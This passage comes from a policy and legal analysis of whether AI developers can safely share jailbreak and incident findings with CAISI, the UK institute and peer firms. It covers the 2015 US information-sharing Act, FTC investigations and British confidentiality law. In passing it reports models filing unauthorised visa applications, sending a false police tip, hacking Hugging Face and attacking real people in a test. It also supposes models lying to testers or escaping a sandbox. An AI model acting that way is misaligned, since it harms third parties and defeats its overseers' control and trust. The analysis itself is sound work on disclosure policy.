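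No source reports that confidential test results from CAISI or the UK institute informed the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and the UK institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. It names CAISI only in connection with later tests of the old and new safeguards, which, according to Anthropic, CAISI agreed were extraordinarily strong. The warning that led to the order came from another company, so keeping CAISI out of a trust community would not have prevented it.

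Arguably, CAISI came in too late. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with it. Specialists at CAISI could have compared the models before a cabinet secretary acted on a phone call. But Anthropic had strong reasons to play the finding down. Sacks claimed that its chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak, though a source close to the company denied this to Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026). Given the worry about China, the administration might have issued the order whatever CAISI told it.

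The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to send them its threat reports before publication. Government action led to this promise, which suggests that pressure doesn't always make companies share less. But Anthropic had just spent more than two weeks without its best products, so the promise is weak evidence of what a firm would volunteer without such pressure.

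The order may have done more harm to sharing between companies. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. The next developer to receive a jailbreak report from a rival will wonder who else will hear about it. A developer that finds a flaw in its own model also has a new reason not to tell Amazon.

### When does a developer share?

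A simple rule captures the developer's choice. Let B be the benefit it expects from sharing a finding, p the probability that sharing leads to enforcement, and C what enforcement would cost it. The developer shares when

B > p × C

The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The benefit is 10 and the cost of enforcement is 400.

| Situation | p | p × C | Benefit minus expected cost | Does it share? |
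|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government member | 1% | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Government member | 4% | 16 | −6 | No |
| Government member with a use restriction | 2% | 8 | 2 | Yes |

A use restriction is a rule that lets an agency receive information but forbids using it for stated purposes, such as enforcement. In this example, the restriction does not bring the probability back to 1%, which seems realistic given how hard tips are to catch. It only has to bring the probability below 2.5%, the developer's break-even point (10 divided by 400). A weaker restriction that left the probability at 3% would cut the expected cost from 16 to 12, but the developer would still keep quiet.

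Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a company's lawyers would have to guess. The example mainly shows that a small change in a small probability can decide whether a company shares a finding when enforcement would cost it far more than sharing would gain it. This is likely to be the usual situation, because most of the benefit of a warning goes to the firms that receive it, while the sender gets some goodwill and the hope of a warning in return.

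The developer can also send a vague message that leaves out the prompts. Suppose this message is worth only 5 to the developer but carries a 1% risk even with a government member in the group. The expected loss from that risk is 4, leaving a net gain of 1. The developer sends the vague message because silence gains nothing and the full report loses 6.

Developers would probably stop sharing serious findings first. If exposure of a minor flaw would mean a loss of only 100 for the developer, a 4% risk of exposure is an expected loss of 4, and the developer still shares. If the loss from exposure rises faster with severity than the sender's own benefit from sharing, a community could keep receiving many minor reports after a government body joined while the serious ones stopped.

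The rule leaves out the risks of silence. A regulator may discover the flaw anyway, and a company that hid it will look worse than one that warned its peers. Suppose silence carries a 2% chance of enforcement, with a loss of 600 because the company concealed the flaw. The expected loss from silence is then 12. Sharing in full with an unrestricted government member still loses 6, but that is now better than silence. The vague message would be better still, unless a regulator treated vagueness as concealment. The threat of enforcement can therefore encourage companies to disclose flaws that are likely to come out.

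A government member might also raise the benefit by contributing its own warnings. With a 4% risk, the developer would share in full only if the benefit exceeded 16. But the developer would receive the institute's warnings whether or not it sent this finding, unless the group made access to warnings depend on sharing findings. Good contributions therefore give a developer a reason to stay in the community, but not necessarily a reason to be candid in it.

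### October 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US government about failures it had discovered in late September, and within a week it received a legal demand for documents about safety incidents. On 8 October it told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not hacked any of the department's systems. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

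On Friday 9 October Anthropic gave details of the incidents to the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. The company published its own report late that day. In a response that Curi and colleagues print in full, the Force's leaders told Anthropic to be open with the public and everyone affected, and to repair the harm. They also said that every AI company must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", and that notifying the government and fixing the damage was "not optional".

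The statement named no penalty or procedure for enforcing this. But it told companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities", which made plain that the Force did not regard reporting as separate from law enforcement. It also warned that the government would not tolerate late notification.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, helps lead it. On Wednesday 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Stanciuc. With both marketing and incident records, the FTC could compare what a company told its customers with what it knew.

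The Force held its first official meeting the next day. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, though the FTC would not name the companies. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

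### Did the disclosure cause the demands?

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's report to the Force did not lead to the FTC's demand, even though the two were five days apart and Ferguson had a role in both bodies.

The FTC's inquiry was already open when Anthropic contacted the State Department. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates its launch to the summer, and the agency confirmed it publicly on 30 September, more than a week before that contact. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, wrote the same day the FTC confirmed the inquiry that the agency expected to demand information in the coming weeks. Walker relayed a report that Ferguson was already preparing demands for documents and testimony.

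OpenAI also received a demand on 14 October, although it had no connection to the visa applications. Anthropic told the Force on a Friday, the following Monday was a federal holiday, and the demands went out on the Wednesday. FTC staff could have added a question about visa applications in that time, but they are unlikely to have drafted the rest of a document of more than 50 pages. No source reports that they added such a question.

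There is better evidence that the Hugging Face incident influenced the FTC. BNN Bloomberg reports that, according to the official who spoke to Reuters, Ferguson was already concerned about the companies and the incident made the matter more urgent. But it is hard to separate the effect of OpenAI's disclosure from that of the break-in itself, which had a victim outside the company. A near miss that only the developer knew about would better isolate the effect of disclosure, but there is no public example of one.

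Anthropic's disclosure also differed from a warning to a trust community. The company sent it to a department whose website the model had misused, and the next day published an account that anyone at the FTC could have read. A firm that shares a jailbreak in confidence wants to avoid this kind of publicity, so the October events are weak evidence of how officials would treat a confidential warning.

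They do give a developer's lawyers reasons to raise their estimate of p. Stan reports that another of the Force's leaders, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about jailbreaks with each other. If reports to that system reach the Force's leaders, FTC chairman Ferguson will see them without any agency having to request them from another. None of the accounts of the Force describes a rule against his using this information in an FTC case. According to BNN Bloomberg, he has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody, so a company that reported such an accident would be giving him evidence for a case he has already argued in public.

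It is unknown whether the demands have made companies less candid. On 23 October, nine days after receiving its demand, Anthropic published its analysis of how Mythos 5 had attacked real people during the UK institute's test. The analysis was fairly candid for a company under investigation, but the UK institute had made the incident public in August, so the FTC could already read about it. A drop in candour would appear first in findings known only inside the company, which leave no public record if the company withholds them.

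## Which US laws limit regulatory use, and do they cover AI findings?

The strongest limit on regulatory use in US law is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act"), which Congress passed so that companies would warn the government and each other about hacking. The Act stops regulators from using much of what companies share. But it deals with attacks on computer systems, so it covers a report of an attempted break-in much better than a finding that a model can help design a pathogen. Its protections have lapsed twice and are due to expire again on 11 December 2026.

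### What counts as a cyber threat indicator

The Act protects two kinds of information. One is a defensive measure, meaning a tool or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. The other is a "cyber threat indicator", which is information necessary to describe or identify something on a list in the statute. The list, which PolicyRisk's *§650 Definitions* reproduces, includes:

- a security vulnerability
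- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- probing of a system for weaknesses
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- the harm an incident caused, including what data the attacker took.

Whether the law covers AI findings depends largely on the term "security control". The law defines this as a control that protects a computer system or its information against unauthorised efforts to harm their confidentiality, integrity or availability. Such a control keeps information secret, unaltered and available to the people who need it. A password check clearly meets this definition, but it is much less clear whether a filter that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen does.

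The sharing must also be for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a computer system or the information on it. Before sharing, the company must remove any personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

The Act doesn't protect everything a company submits alongside a cyber threat indicator. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which has no legal force of its own, gives the example of a hacked computer. The whole contents of its hard drive would probably fall outside the Act, while indicators extracted from it would qualify. A developer would likewise have to separate the prompts that make up a jailbreak from the emails about who knew of it and when. Other developers need the prompts and would lose little without the emails.

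### What regulators may do with it

The Act lets federal agencies use shared indicators only for the purposes it lists, according to the official text in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Agencies may use them for cybersecurity, to identify threats and vulnerabilities, to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, including weapons of mass destruction, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes.

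A separate clause stops federal, state and local governments from using the information "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities" of a company. The word "lawful" could lead to disputes. Suppose the pathogen jailbreak counted as an indicator, and the FTC accused the model's developer of advertising the model deceptively. The FTC would argue that the clause does not apply because deceptive advertising is unlawful. The developer would reply that consumer protection is not on the list of permitted uses. The developer probably has the better argument, because the list is closed and applies whether or not the company behaved lawfully.

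The developer's position would be weaker in a case about poor security, because the FTC could argue that punishing weak safeguards serves the permitted purpose of protecting computer systems. The developer could then rely only on the clause on lawful activities, and the FTC would again answer that the conduct was unlawful. The text doesn't settle who would win.

The Act leaves a bigger gap in criminal cases. The listed crimes include those in section 1030 of the federal criminal code, the main US law against hacking. If a developer's model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the Act would not keep the developer's report from prosecutors.

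The Act also lets agencies with specific authority over cybersecurity use shared information when they write or implement rules for computer systems. The two departments' guidance describes this as a narrow exception to keep regulators informed about current threats. Still, a developer's warning could contribute to a rule that the developer later has to follow.

All these limits apply to what a company gives the government. They don't protect the company's own files from the FTC, because the Act expressly allows "legally compelled participation in a Federal investigation". An official who used the warning to tip off the FTC would break the Act. The statute requires audits, and sanctions for officials who knowingly violate it, but someone would have to discover the tip before the official could be sanctioned.

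On its face, the clause on lawful activities might have applied to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, because the order restricted a release that had apparently been lawful until then. That would depend on whether Amazon shared an indicator in the way the Act requires when it phoned the Treasury secretary. The government could also have said it was responding to a cybersecurity threat.

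A developer might be more surprised by how widely its report is shared under the Act. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must automatically pass what it receives to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. When a company reports to another agency, federal procedures must ensure that the same group receives the information "as quickly as operationally practicable". The director of national intelligence now chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman helps lead.

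The Act controls how information is used but requires wide distribution, whereas a trust community tries to control both use and distribution. A developer that mainly fears ending up in court may accept the Act's terms, but one that fears another phone call like June's would be less comfortable because more senior officials would know about the finding.

### Does a report to CAISI qualify?

A report to CAISI gets nearly all the Act's protections if it contains an indicator or a defensive measure. The exception is protection from lawsuits over the sharing itself. To get that, a company generally has to use the official DHS channel, which accepts reports by email, web form or automated feed to CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

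| Protection | Report through the DHS channel | Report to CAISI | Warning to other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on government use | Yes | Yes | Only once a copy reaches the government under the Act |
| Exemption from public records requests | Yes | Yes | Only once a copy reaches the government under the Act |
| No waiver of privilege or trade secrets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection from lawsuits over the sharing | Yes | Usually no | Yes |

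The second protection is a disclosure exemption, which lets an agency withhold information from the public. The Act's exemption is unusually firm because it requires the government to withhold indicators. It also applies to state and local records laws.

Under the third, a company can give the federal government a privileged legal analysis or a trade secret without losing the privilege or the trade secret protection. This applies only to disclosures to the federal government. A developer could therefore send its lawyers' analysis of a jailbreak to CAISI and keep the privilege, but would risk losing it by sending the same document to another member of the community, such as Microsoft.

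The Act's protection from lawsuits covers only suits over the sharing itself, according to CNAS (2026), a US think tank on security policy. A business partner could not sue the developer for including the partner's technical data in a warning, but Florida could still sue over the flaw that the warning described. The Act also says that receiving a warning creates no duty to act on it, which should reassure a company that takes three weeks to fix a flaw its rival has pointed out.

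Under the guidance, a company that sends an indicator to another agency, such as CAISI, lacks this protection even if that agency immediately forwards it to DHS. There are two exceptions. A company is protected when it discusses an indicator it has already shared through the proper channel, and when it talks to its own federal regulator about a threat. CAISI isn't a regulator, so only the first exception could help. A careful developer would therefore email the jailbreak to CISA before discussing it with CAISI. This would take a few minutes, but the email would also start automatic distribution to other departments.

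The president could solve this more neatly, without new legislation, by designating a second official channel. The Act allows one in a suitable federal body outside the Department of Defense, after the president gives Congress 30 days' notice and certifies that the channel is necessary. The Department of Commerce receives indicators under the Act, so it looks eligible, and CAISI could run the channel for it. The same rules on distribution would apply.

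Companies that receive an indicator under the Act must also obey lawful restrictions the sender places on it. This gives Traffic Light Protocol labels some legal force between companies that the labels lack on their own. The clause applies to recipients outside the federal government, so an AMBER label may not bind CAISI in the same way.

These protections don't cover sharing with the UK institute, because the Act authorises sharing only with federal bodies and "non-Federal entities", a term it defines to exclude foreign powers. If a developer sent one message to five companies, CAISI and the UK institute, the Act could protect the copies sent within the United States but not the one sent to the UK institute.

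### Five AI findings

Congress wrote the Act's definitions before large language models existed. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers updated in May 2026, notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. The Act does not exclude AI systems, because they run on computers and can have security vulnerabilities like any other software, but each AI finding has to fit one of the existing definitions.

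| Report | Is it a cyber threat indicator? |
|---|---|
| Attempted theft of model weights | Covered |
| New jailbreak | Doubtful; depends on what the safeguard protects |
| Unexpected biological capability | Outside |
| Deceptive behaviour in testing | Mostly outside, unless the model attacks a system |
| Breach of the developer's own safety policy | Outside, apart from any security flaw involved |

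**Attempted theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. They are information on a computer system, and an intruder who tries to copy them threatens their confidentiality. The developer could share the intruder's internet addresses and method of entry, and describe what the intruder took.

It is less clear whether the Act covers distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. The rival might use ordinary paid accounts and violate only the terms of service, and the Act excludes conduct that solely breaches a consumer agreement. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that lawmakers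 should update the Act to cover distillation attacks.

A developer would call a new jailbreak a method of defeating a security control, because it defeats a safeguard. This argument is strong if the jailbreak makes an AI assistant reveal a customer's files, because the safeguard was protecting information on a system. It is also fairly strong for the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one. The definition refers to "an information system", which need not belong to the company whose safeguard was defeated.

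The pathogen jailbreak is harder to fit under the Act. The filter it bypasses protects people from disease, and the model's files stay secret, intact and available when the filter fails. The developer could reasonably argue that the jailbreak harms the system's integrity by making it do what its operator has forbidden, but a regulator could answer that the Act would then cover almost any misuse of software. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument for the existing definitions covering "a lot of what we need for AI". A company's lawyers will want more certainty than that before they send information that could seriously harm the company.

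The earlier invented example shows why doubt matters. There, a government member raised the risk of enforcement to 4%, a use restriction brought it down to 2%, and the developer would share only below 2.5%. Let q be the probability that the Act covers the jailbreak. The developer's overall risk is then

2% × q + 4% × (1 − q)

If q is 50%, the risk is 3% and the developer does not share. It shares only if q is above 75%, so a protection that probably applies may not change the developer's decision.

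**An unexpected biological capability.** Suppose a developer's routine tests show that its new model, which has no safeguards yet, can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A report of this finding is not an indicator, because it describes what the product can do rather than an attack or a failed safeguard. The Act's list of permitted uses mentions weapons of mass destruction, but the list applies only to information that already qualifies.

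**Deceptive behaviour in testing.** A report that a model lied to its testers about whether it finished a task is not covered, because the lie did not threaten a computer system. If the model exploits a flaw in its sandbox and reaches the internet, the method of escape would be covered. The definition of a cybersecurity threat refers to an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm a system, and it does not require that a person carry out the action. The model's reasoning before the escape would be covered only if other companies needed it to understand the method. Other developers might care most about that reasoning, as they would with Mythos 5's belief that its targets were simulated.

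**A breach of the developer's own safety policy.** The Act has no category for a report that a company released a model before finishing the tests its policy requires. If the company had instead broken its policy by storing model weights on a poorly secured server, the server's weakness would be a security vulnerability. The Act defines vulnerabilities to include flaws in a "process or procedure", so unsafe practices can count as well as flawed code. But other companies don't need to know that the weakness also broke a policy, so the Act probably doesn't cover that part of the report.

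The Act therefore fits best when the developer is the victim of an attack, and worst when the developer made a mistake or built something dangerous. Companies already have fairly good reasons to report attacks on themselves. They need protection more when they report their own mistakes or dangerous products, because those reports could become evidence against them.

### Two lapses and another deadline

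Even the covered reports depend on a law that Congress has let lapse twice. Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) lists the lapses as 1 October to 12 November 2025 and 31 January to 3 February 2026.

The second gap ended when President Trump signed a spending law that extended the Act to 30 September 2026. The extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to a law firm's note, Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that in early September the Senate and then the House passed a stopgap funding bill that moved the deadline to 11 December. That became the new expiry date, and the Act was still in force in late November.

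The Act's next extension depends on an argument about social media. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, opposes a long renewal unless Congress also bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on 1 November to keep the House provision, and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration also want a straightforward extension. Because the dispute has little to do with whether the Act works, it is harder for a developer to predict whether the Act will be renewed.

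If the Act lapses, it still protects information that companies shared earlier, but warnings sent during the gap are protected only if Congress later covers them retroactively. A developer that reported an attempted theft of its weights in October 2025 had no guarantee that Congress would do so, although it did. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise waiting a few weeks for Congress to renew the law, but by then the thieves could have tried the same method elsewhere.

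Sources disagree about how much harm the lapses did. The business groups wrote that the speed of sharing depends on the Act's legal certainty. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies may become less willing to share if the Act expires. But Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding their sharing.

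Daniel gives only an impression, but he had little reason to play the damage down, because he runs a sharing group and would benefit from the Act's renewal. His impression suggests that people who already trust each other keep talking when the law is uncertain, though they may also have expected Congress to renew the Act. An AI community with a government member would be new, and its members would not yet have that habit, so if Daniel is right, short renewals would hurt that kind of community.

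Developers would also have to write the Act into their agreements. A clause providing for sharing under the 2015 Act is of little use if the Act could expire in a week, so the parties would need a second clause for lapses. That clause might automatically pause reports to CAISI, but the government would then stop receiving them for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Older and broader protections

Several other laws protect information that companies give the government, and they don't expire every few months. But most only keep the information from the public, so the FTC can still read it.

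| Law | Does it keep the information from the public? | Does it limit regulatory use? | Does a report to CAISI qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it contains an indicator or defensive measure |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Yes | Yes, with gaps | No; the report must go to DHS |
| Public records exemption for trade secrets | Yes | No | Usually |
| Exemption for cooperative research agreements | Yes | No | Only under such an agreement |
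| Trade Secrets Act | Yes, by punishing officials who leak | No | Yes, if the information is commercially sensitive |

#### The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002

The 2002 Act is the only other law here with a real use restriction. If a company voluntarily gives DHS information about the security of critical infrastructure, with a written statement asking for protection, the government must keep the information from the public. No federal, state or local authority may use information submitted in good faith directly in a civil case without the company's written consent. Officials may still use it to investigate or prosecute crimes.

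The Act forbids the FTC to submit the report in court. Because of the word "directly," it is less clear whether the Act forbids the FTC to use the report as a tip, such as by asking a question based on it. The FTC may also use the same facts if it obtains them independently.

It covers a broader range of information than the 2015 Act. The statutory definition includes security tests, risk evaluations and past operational problems, provided they relate to an attack on critical infrastructure or to the infrastructure's ability to resist one. A developer's test of how its model withstands attack could qualify if the model counted as critical infrastructure, meaning a system so vital that its loss would badly damage security, the economy or public health.

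Many AI findings may not meet that condition. Findings about a model that helps run a power grid could plausibly qualify. Findings about a model still in the laboratory, which nobody depends on yet, probably would not, and developers make many of their most worrying discoveries at that stage. A new biological capability would also be hard to bring under the Act, which protects information about threats to infrastructure, because the finding concerns the model's danger to the public.

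#### Public records exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request a federal agency's records, which would include CAISI's copy of a warning. The main exemption for business information covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and came from outside the government.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A jailbreak report would normally meet that test if the developer had shared it only within the community and CAISI had promised confidentiality. A written promise from CAISI is therefore useful even if it binds no other agency. The exemption also covers a much wider range of subjects than the 2015 Act. It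 could cover the biological capability, the deceptive behaviour and the breach of policy, because all three concern a commercial product.

The exemption may not fully cover information that CAISI produces itself, such as a flaw it finds when testing a model, because the government created that finding. The law on cooperative research and development agreements, under which federal laboratories work with companies, helps by protecting a partner's confidential information. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company.

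The legal form of a developer's agreement with CAISI therefore matters. The 2024 agreements were memorandums of understanding, and it is unclear whether the renegotiated versions qualify as cooperative research agreements. A developer that expects CAISI to test its models for years has good reason to ask for a cooperative research agreement. That agreement would still not protect it from the FTC, because an exemption from public requests does not stop one agency from giving documents to another.

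#### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An offender can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. In effect, the Act usually requires agencies to apply the main disclosure exemption for business information, which would otherwise be optional.

The Act punishes leaks, but it does not clearly stop an official from giving information to another agency for official work. If CAISI handed a developer's report to the FTC, both could argue that the law allowed it. The FTC would then have the report as evidence, though its staff would also have to keep it from the public.

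The Act could restrict CAISI more when it shares information than when it receives it. Suppose CAISI tested Google DeepMind's model, found a serious flaw and wanted to warn the other developers. The details could well be confidential business information, and the recipients would be Google DeepMind's competitors. An official would want written consent or clear legal authority before sending the warning. A community that includes CAISI should therefore collect that consent when members join, rather than negotiate it after an attacker has found the flaw.

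### Could Congress protect AI findings?

Only Congress could make CAISI's promise of confidentiality bind the FTC and the rest of the government. There is some demand for such a law. According to Bureaucracy Times, Congress's Government Accountability Office reported on 20 November 2026 that experts considered uncertainty over liability a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The report's 16 policy options included long-term liability protection for sharing.

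The simplest route would be to amend the 2015 Act, which would mean changing at least two definitions. "Security control" would need to include safeguards against dangerous outputs, and "cybersecurity purpose" would need to include protecting people as well as computers. If Congress changed only the first, it would be unclear whether the Act covers the pathogen jailbreak. Both changes together still would not cover a new biological capability in a model without safeguards, so Congress would also need to add a category for dangerous capabilities. Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act unchanged for a few years while it works out such updates, which seems sensible given how long the simple renewal has taken.

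Congress could also pass a statute for CAISI. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given CAISI's predecessor a basis in law, but Congress never passed it. In September 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. It is unclear whether the bill would establish CAISI in law or protect what companies report. Less than a week later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone.

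A statute that established CAISI without restricting the use of shared findings would solve only part of the problem. It might make CAISI's budget and leadership more stable, which developers would welcome. But it could also give CAISI powers to demand information, and the developer with the pathogen jailbreak would then be sharing its findings with something closer to a regulator.

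## What would stop British regulators using what the UK institute hears?

Little in British law would stop them. Parliament has never passed a statute for the UK institute, so it has no powers over developers and no statutory restrictions of its own on what it does with their secrets. A developer that confides in it relies on their agreement and the general law of confidence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) can make a firmer promise of confidentiality because a statute limits what it may disclose. Australia has gone further and put a full restriction on use into law.

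### A unit of a ministry

The UK institute is legally part of the Cabinet Office, so a developer that signs an agreement with it is dealing with the government. When ministers set it up, they said it was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. They also asked it to build channels for sharing information with policymakers, companies and foreign partners.

A British ministry doesn't usually need a statute to share information. Lawyers argue about how far this freedom goes, but on the usual view a minister may do whatever a private person could do unless some law forbids it. On that view, the institute could send a developer's finding to a regulator without first finding a legal power to do so, and a developer who objected would have to find a law against it.

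Ministers also expect the institute's knowledge to reach policymakers. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that one of the institute's purposes was to ground government action and policy in independent evidence. After the summer's incidents with AI agents, he said the institute would supply evidence for possible changes to the Cyber Assessment Framework, which regulators can use to judge companies' security. As under the 2015 US Act, a developer's warning could therefore help tighten a standard that the developer later has to meet.

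Several proposals from autumn 2026 would add regulatory powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt a release. None of the ten is about protecting information that developers volunteer. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that Parliament's human rights committee wants a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth".

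In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised only to consider how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) under the rules that accompany its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Four days earlier, Breese (2026) had described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

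If a bill gave the institute powers over developers, the institute could no longer assure them that it is not a regulator. But the bill might also protect developers' secrets better. The laws that empower Britain's data protection and competition regulators make it a crime for their staff to disclose a company's information without lawful authority. Those laws have many exceptions, but no equivalent covers the institute's staff, and the bill could add one.

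### What could block a referral?

British regulators would care about different findings. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, would want to hear about a jailbreak that exposed customers' files, and Ofcom, the online safety regulator, about one that made a chatbot produce illegal images. The pathogen jailbreak doesn't fit either regulator's remit well. The Competition and Markets Authority might take it up, because it polices misleading claims to consumers, much as the FTC does in the United States. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for such claims without going to court.

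If the institute wanted to pass a finding to a British regulator, the developer's main protection would be the law of confidence. Anyone, including an official, who receives secret information in circumstances that call for secrecy must not misuse it, even without a contract. In *R (Ingenious Media) v HMRC* (2016), a senior tax official had talked to two journalists, off the record, about a businessman and the film investment schemes he promoted. The Supreme Court held that a public body that receives confidential information in the course of its duties generally must not use it for other purposes.

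But a strong enough public interest overrides the duty. In *Woolgar v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (1999), the police had interviewed a nurse after a patient died and had brought no charges. The nursing regulator asked for the interview, and the Court of Appeal allowed the police to hand it over because the regulator's work protected public health and safety. The court added that the police should normally tell the person interviewed first, so that they can ask a court to intervene.

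A regulator that wanted details of the pathogen jailbreak would rely on *Woolgar*, and it would have a decent argument, since nearly every finding that matters to a trust community concerns public safety. The developer would at least have a claim to be told before any disclosure. The public accounts of CAISI's agreements don't mention a similar claim.

A written agreement could improve on this by naming the regulators that may not receive a finding and requiring notice before any disclosure. The names matter because the Competition and Markets Authority is a government department, though one without a minister, so a promise not to share findings "outside government" might still allow the institute to share them with that authority. Other laws add little protection. Data protection law restricts the sharing of personal data, and the Official Secrets Act makes some leaks criminal, but neither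 does much to prevent an official referral of a technical finding.

As in the United States, regulators could still demand documents. The Commissioner can issue information notices requiring people and organisations to supply information for an investigation, and the other two regulators have similar powers.

The Cabinet Office already has a close relationship with the ICO. It is one of the two departments that signed a memorandum with the ICO for the government. In the memorandum, the government promised a "no surprises approach" and agreed to invite the Commissioner to two senior government boards every six months (HM Government, 2026). The memorandum covers how government looks after people's data, so it creates no channel for jailbreak reports. It also contains no promise to hold back what companies disclose.

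### Freedom of information

Anyone can ask the Cabinet Office for the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Some of the Act's exemptions are absolute, but others are qualified, which means officials may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release.

| Exemption | What it covers | Can the public interest override it? |
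|---|---|---|
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm a business | Yes |
| National security (section 24) | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| Information given in confidence (section 41) | Information from outside the public body, if its source could sue over the release | Not directly, but a public interest defence can defeat the lawsuit and with it the exemption |
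| Security bodies (section 23) | Information from or about GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and other listed bodies | No |

Officials could easily withhold the prompts in the warning about the pathogen jailbreak, since nobody could seriously argue that the public needs them. The dates would be harder to withhold, because the public has a real interest in knowing how long the company kept selling the model after it discovered the problem. Officials might well black out everything except the dates, which are the part a plaintiff's lawyer would want.

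The confidence exemption is the developer's best protection because the usual balancing test does not apply to it, but it covers only what the institute received from outside. If the institute finds a flaw through its own tests, it would have to rely mainly on the commercial and national security exemptions. A minister can sign a certificate that national security requires the exemption. The certificate is hard to challenge, but officials must still weigh the public interest.

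The same warning would be safer with the NCSC because it is part of GCHQ, which is on the Act's list of security bodies. The institute is not on that list. Parliament could protect what developers tell the institute by passing a statute that forbids the institute to disclose it, because the Act has another absolute exemption for information that a statute prohibits an authority from releasing.

As with the American exemptions, a regulator could still read the warning.

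### The promise the NCSC makes

The closest British model for a trust community is the ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the NCSC. Companies that suffer a cyber-attack want the NCSC's help, but they know the ICO may fine them for poor security. The two bodies therefore agreed that the NCSC will not give the ICO information from an organisation it is helping with a cyber incident unless the organisation consents.

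The promise holds even when the NCSC sees that a company may have a legal duty to tell the ICO about an incident. The NCSC reminds the company to consider its duties, but it will not advise whether the duty applies or notify the ICO on the company's behalf. While an attack is still doing damage, the ICO tries to let the company deal with the NCSC and its own incident responders first.

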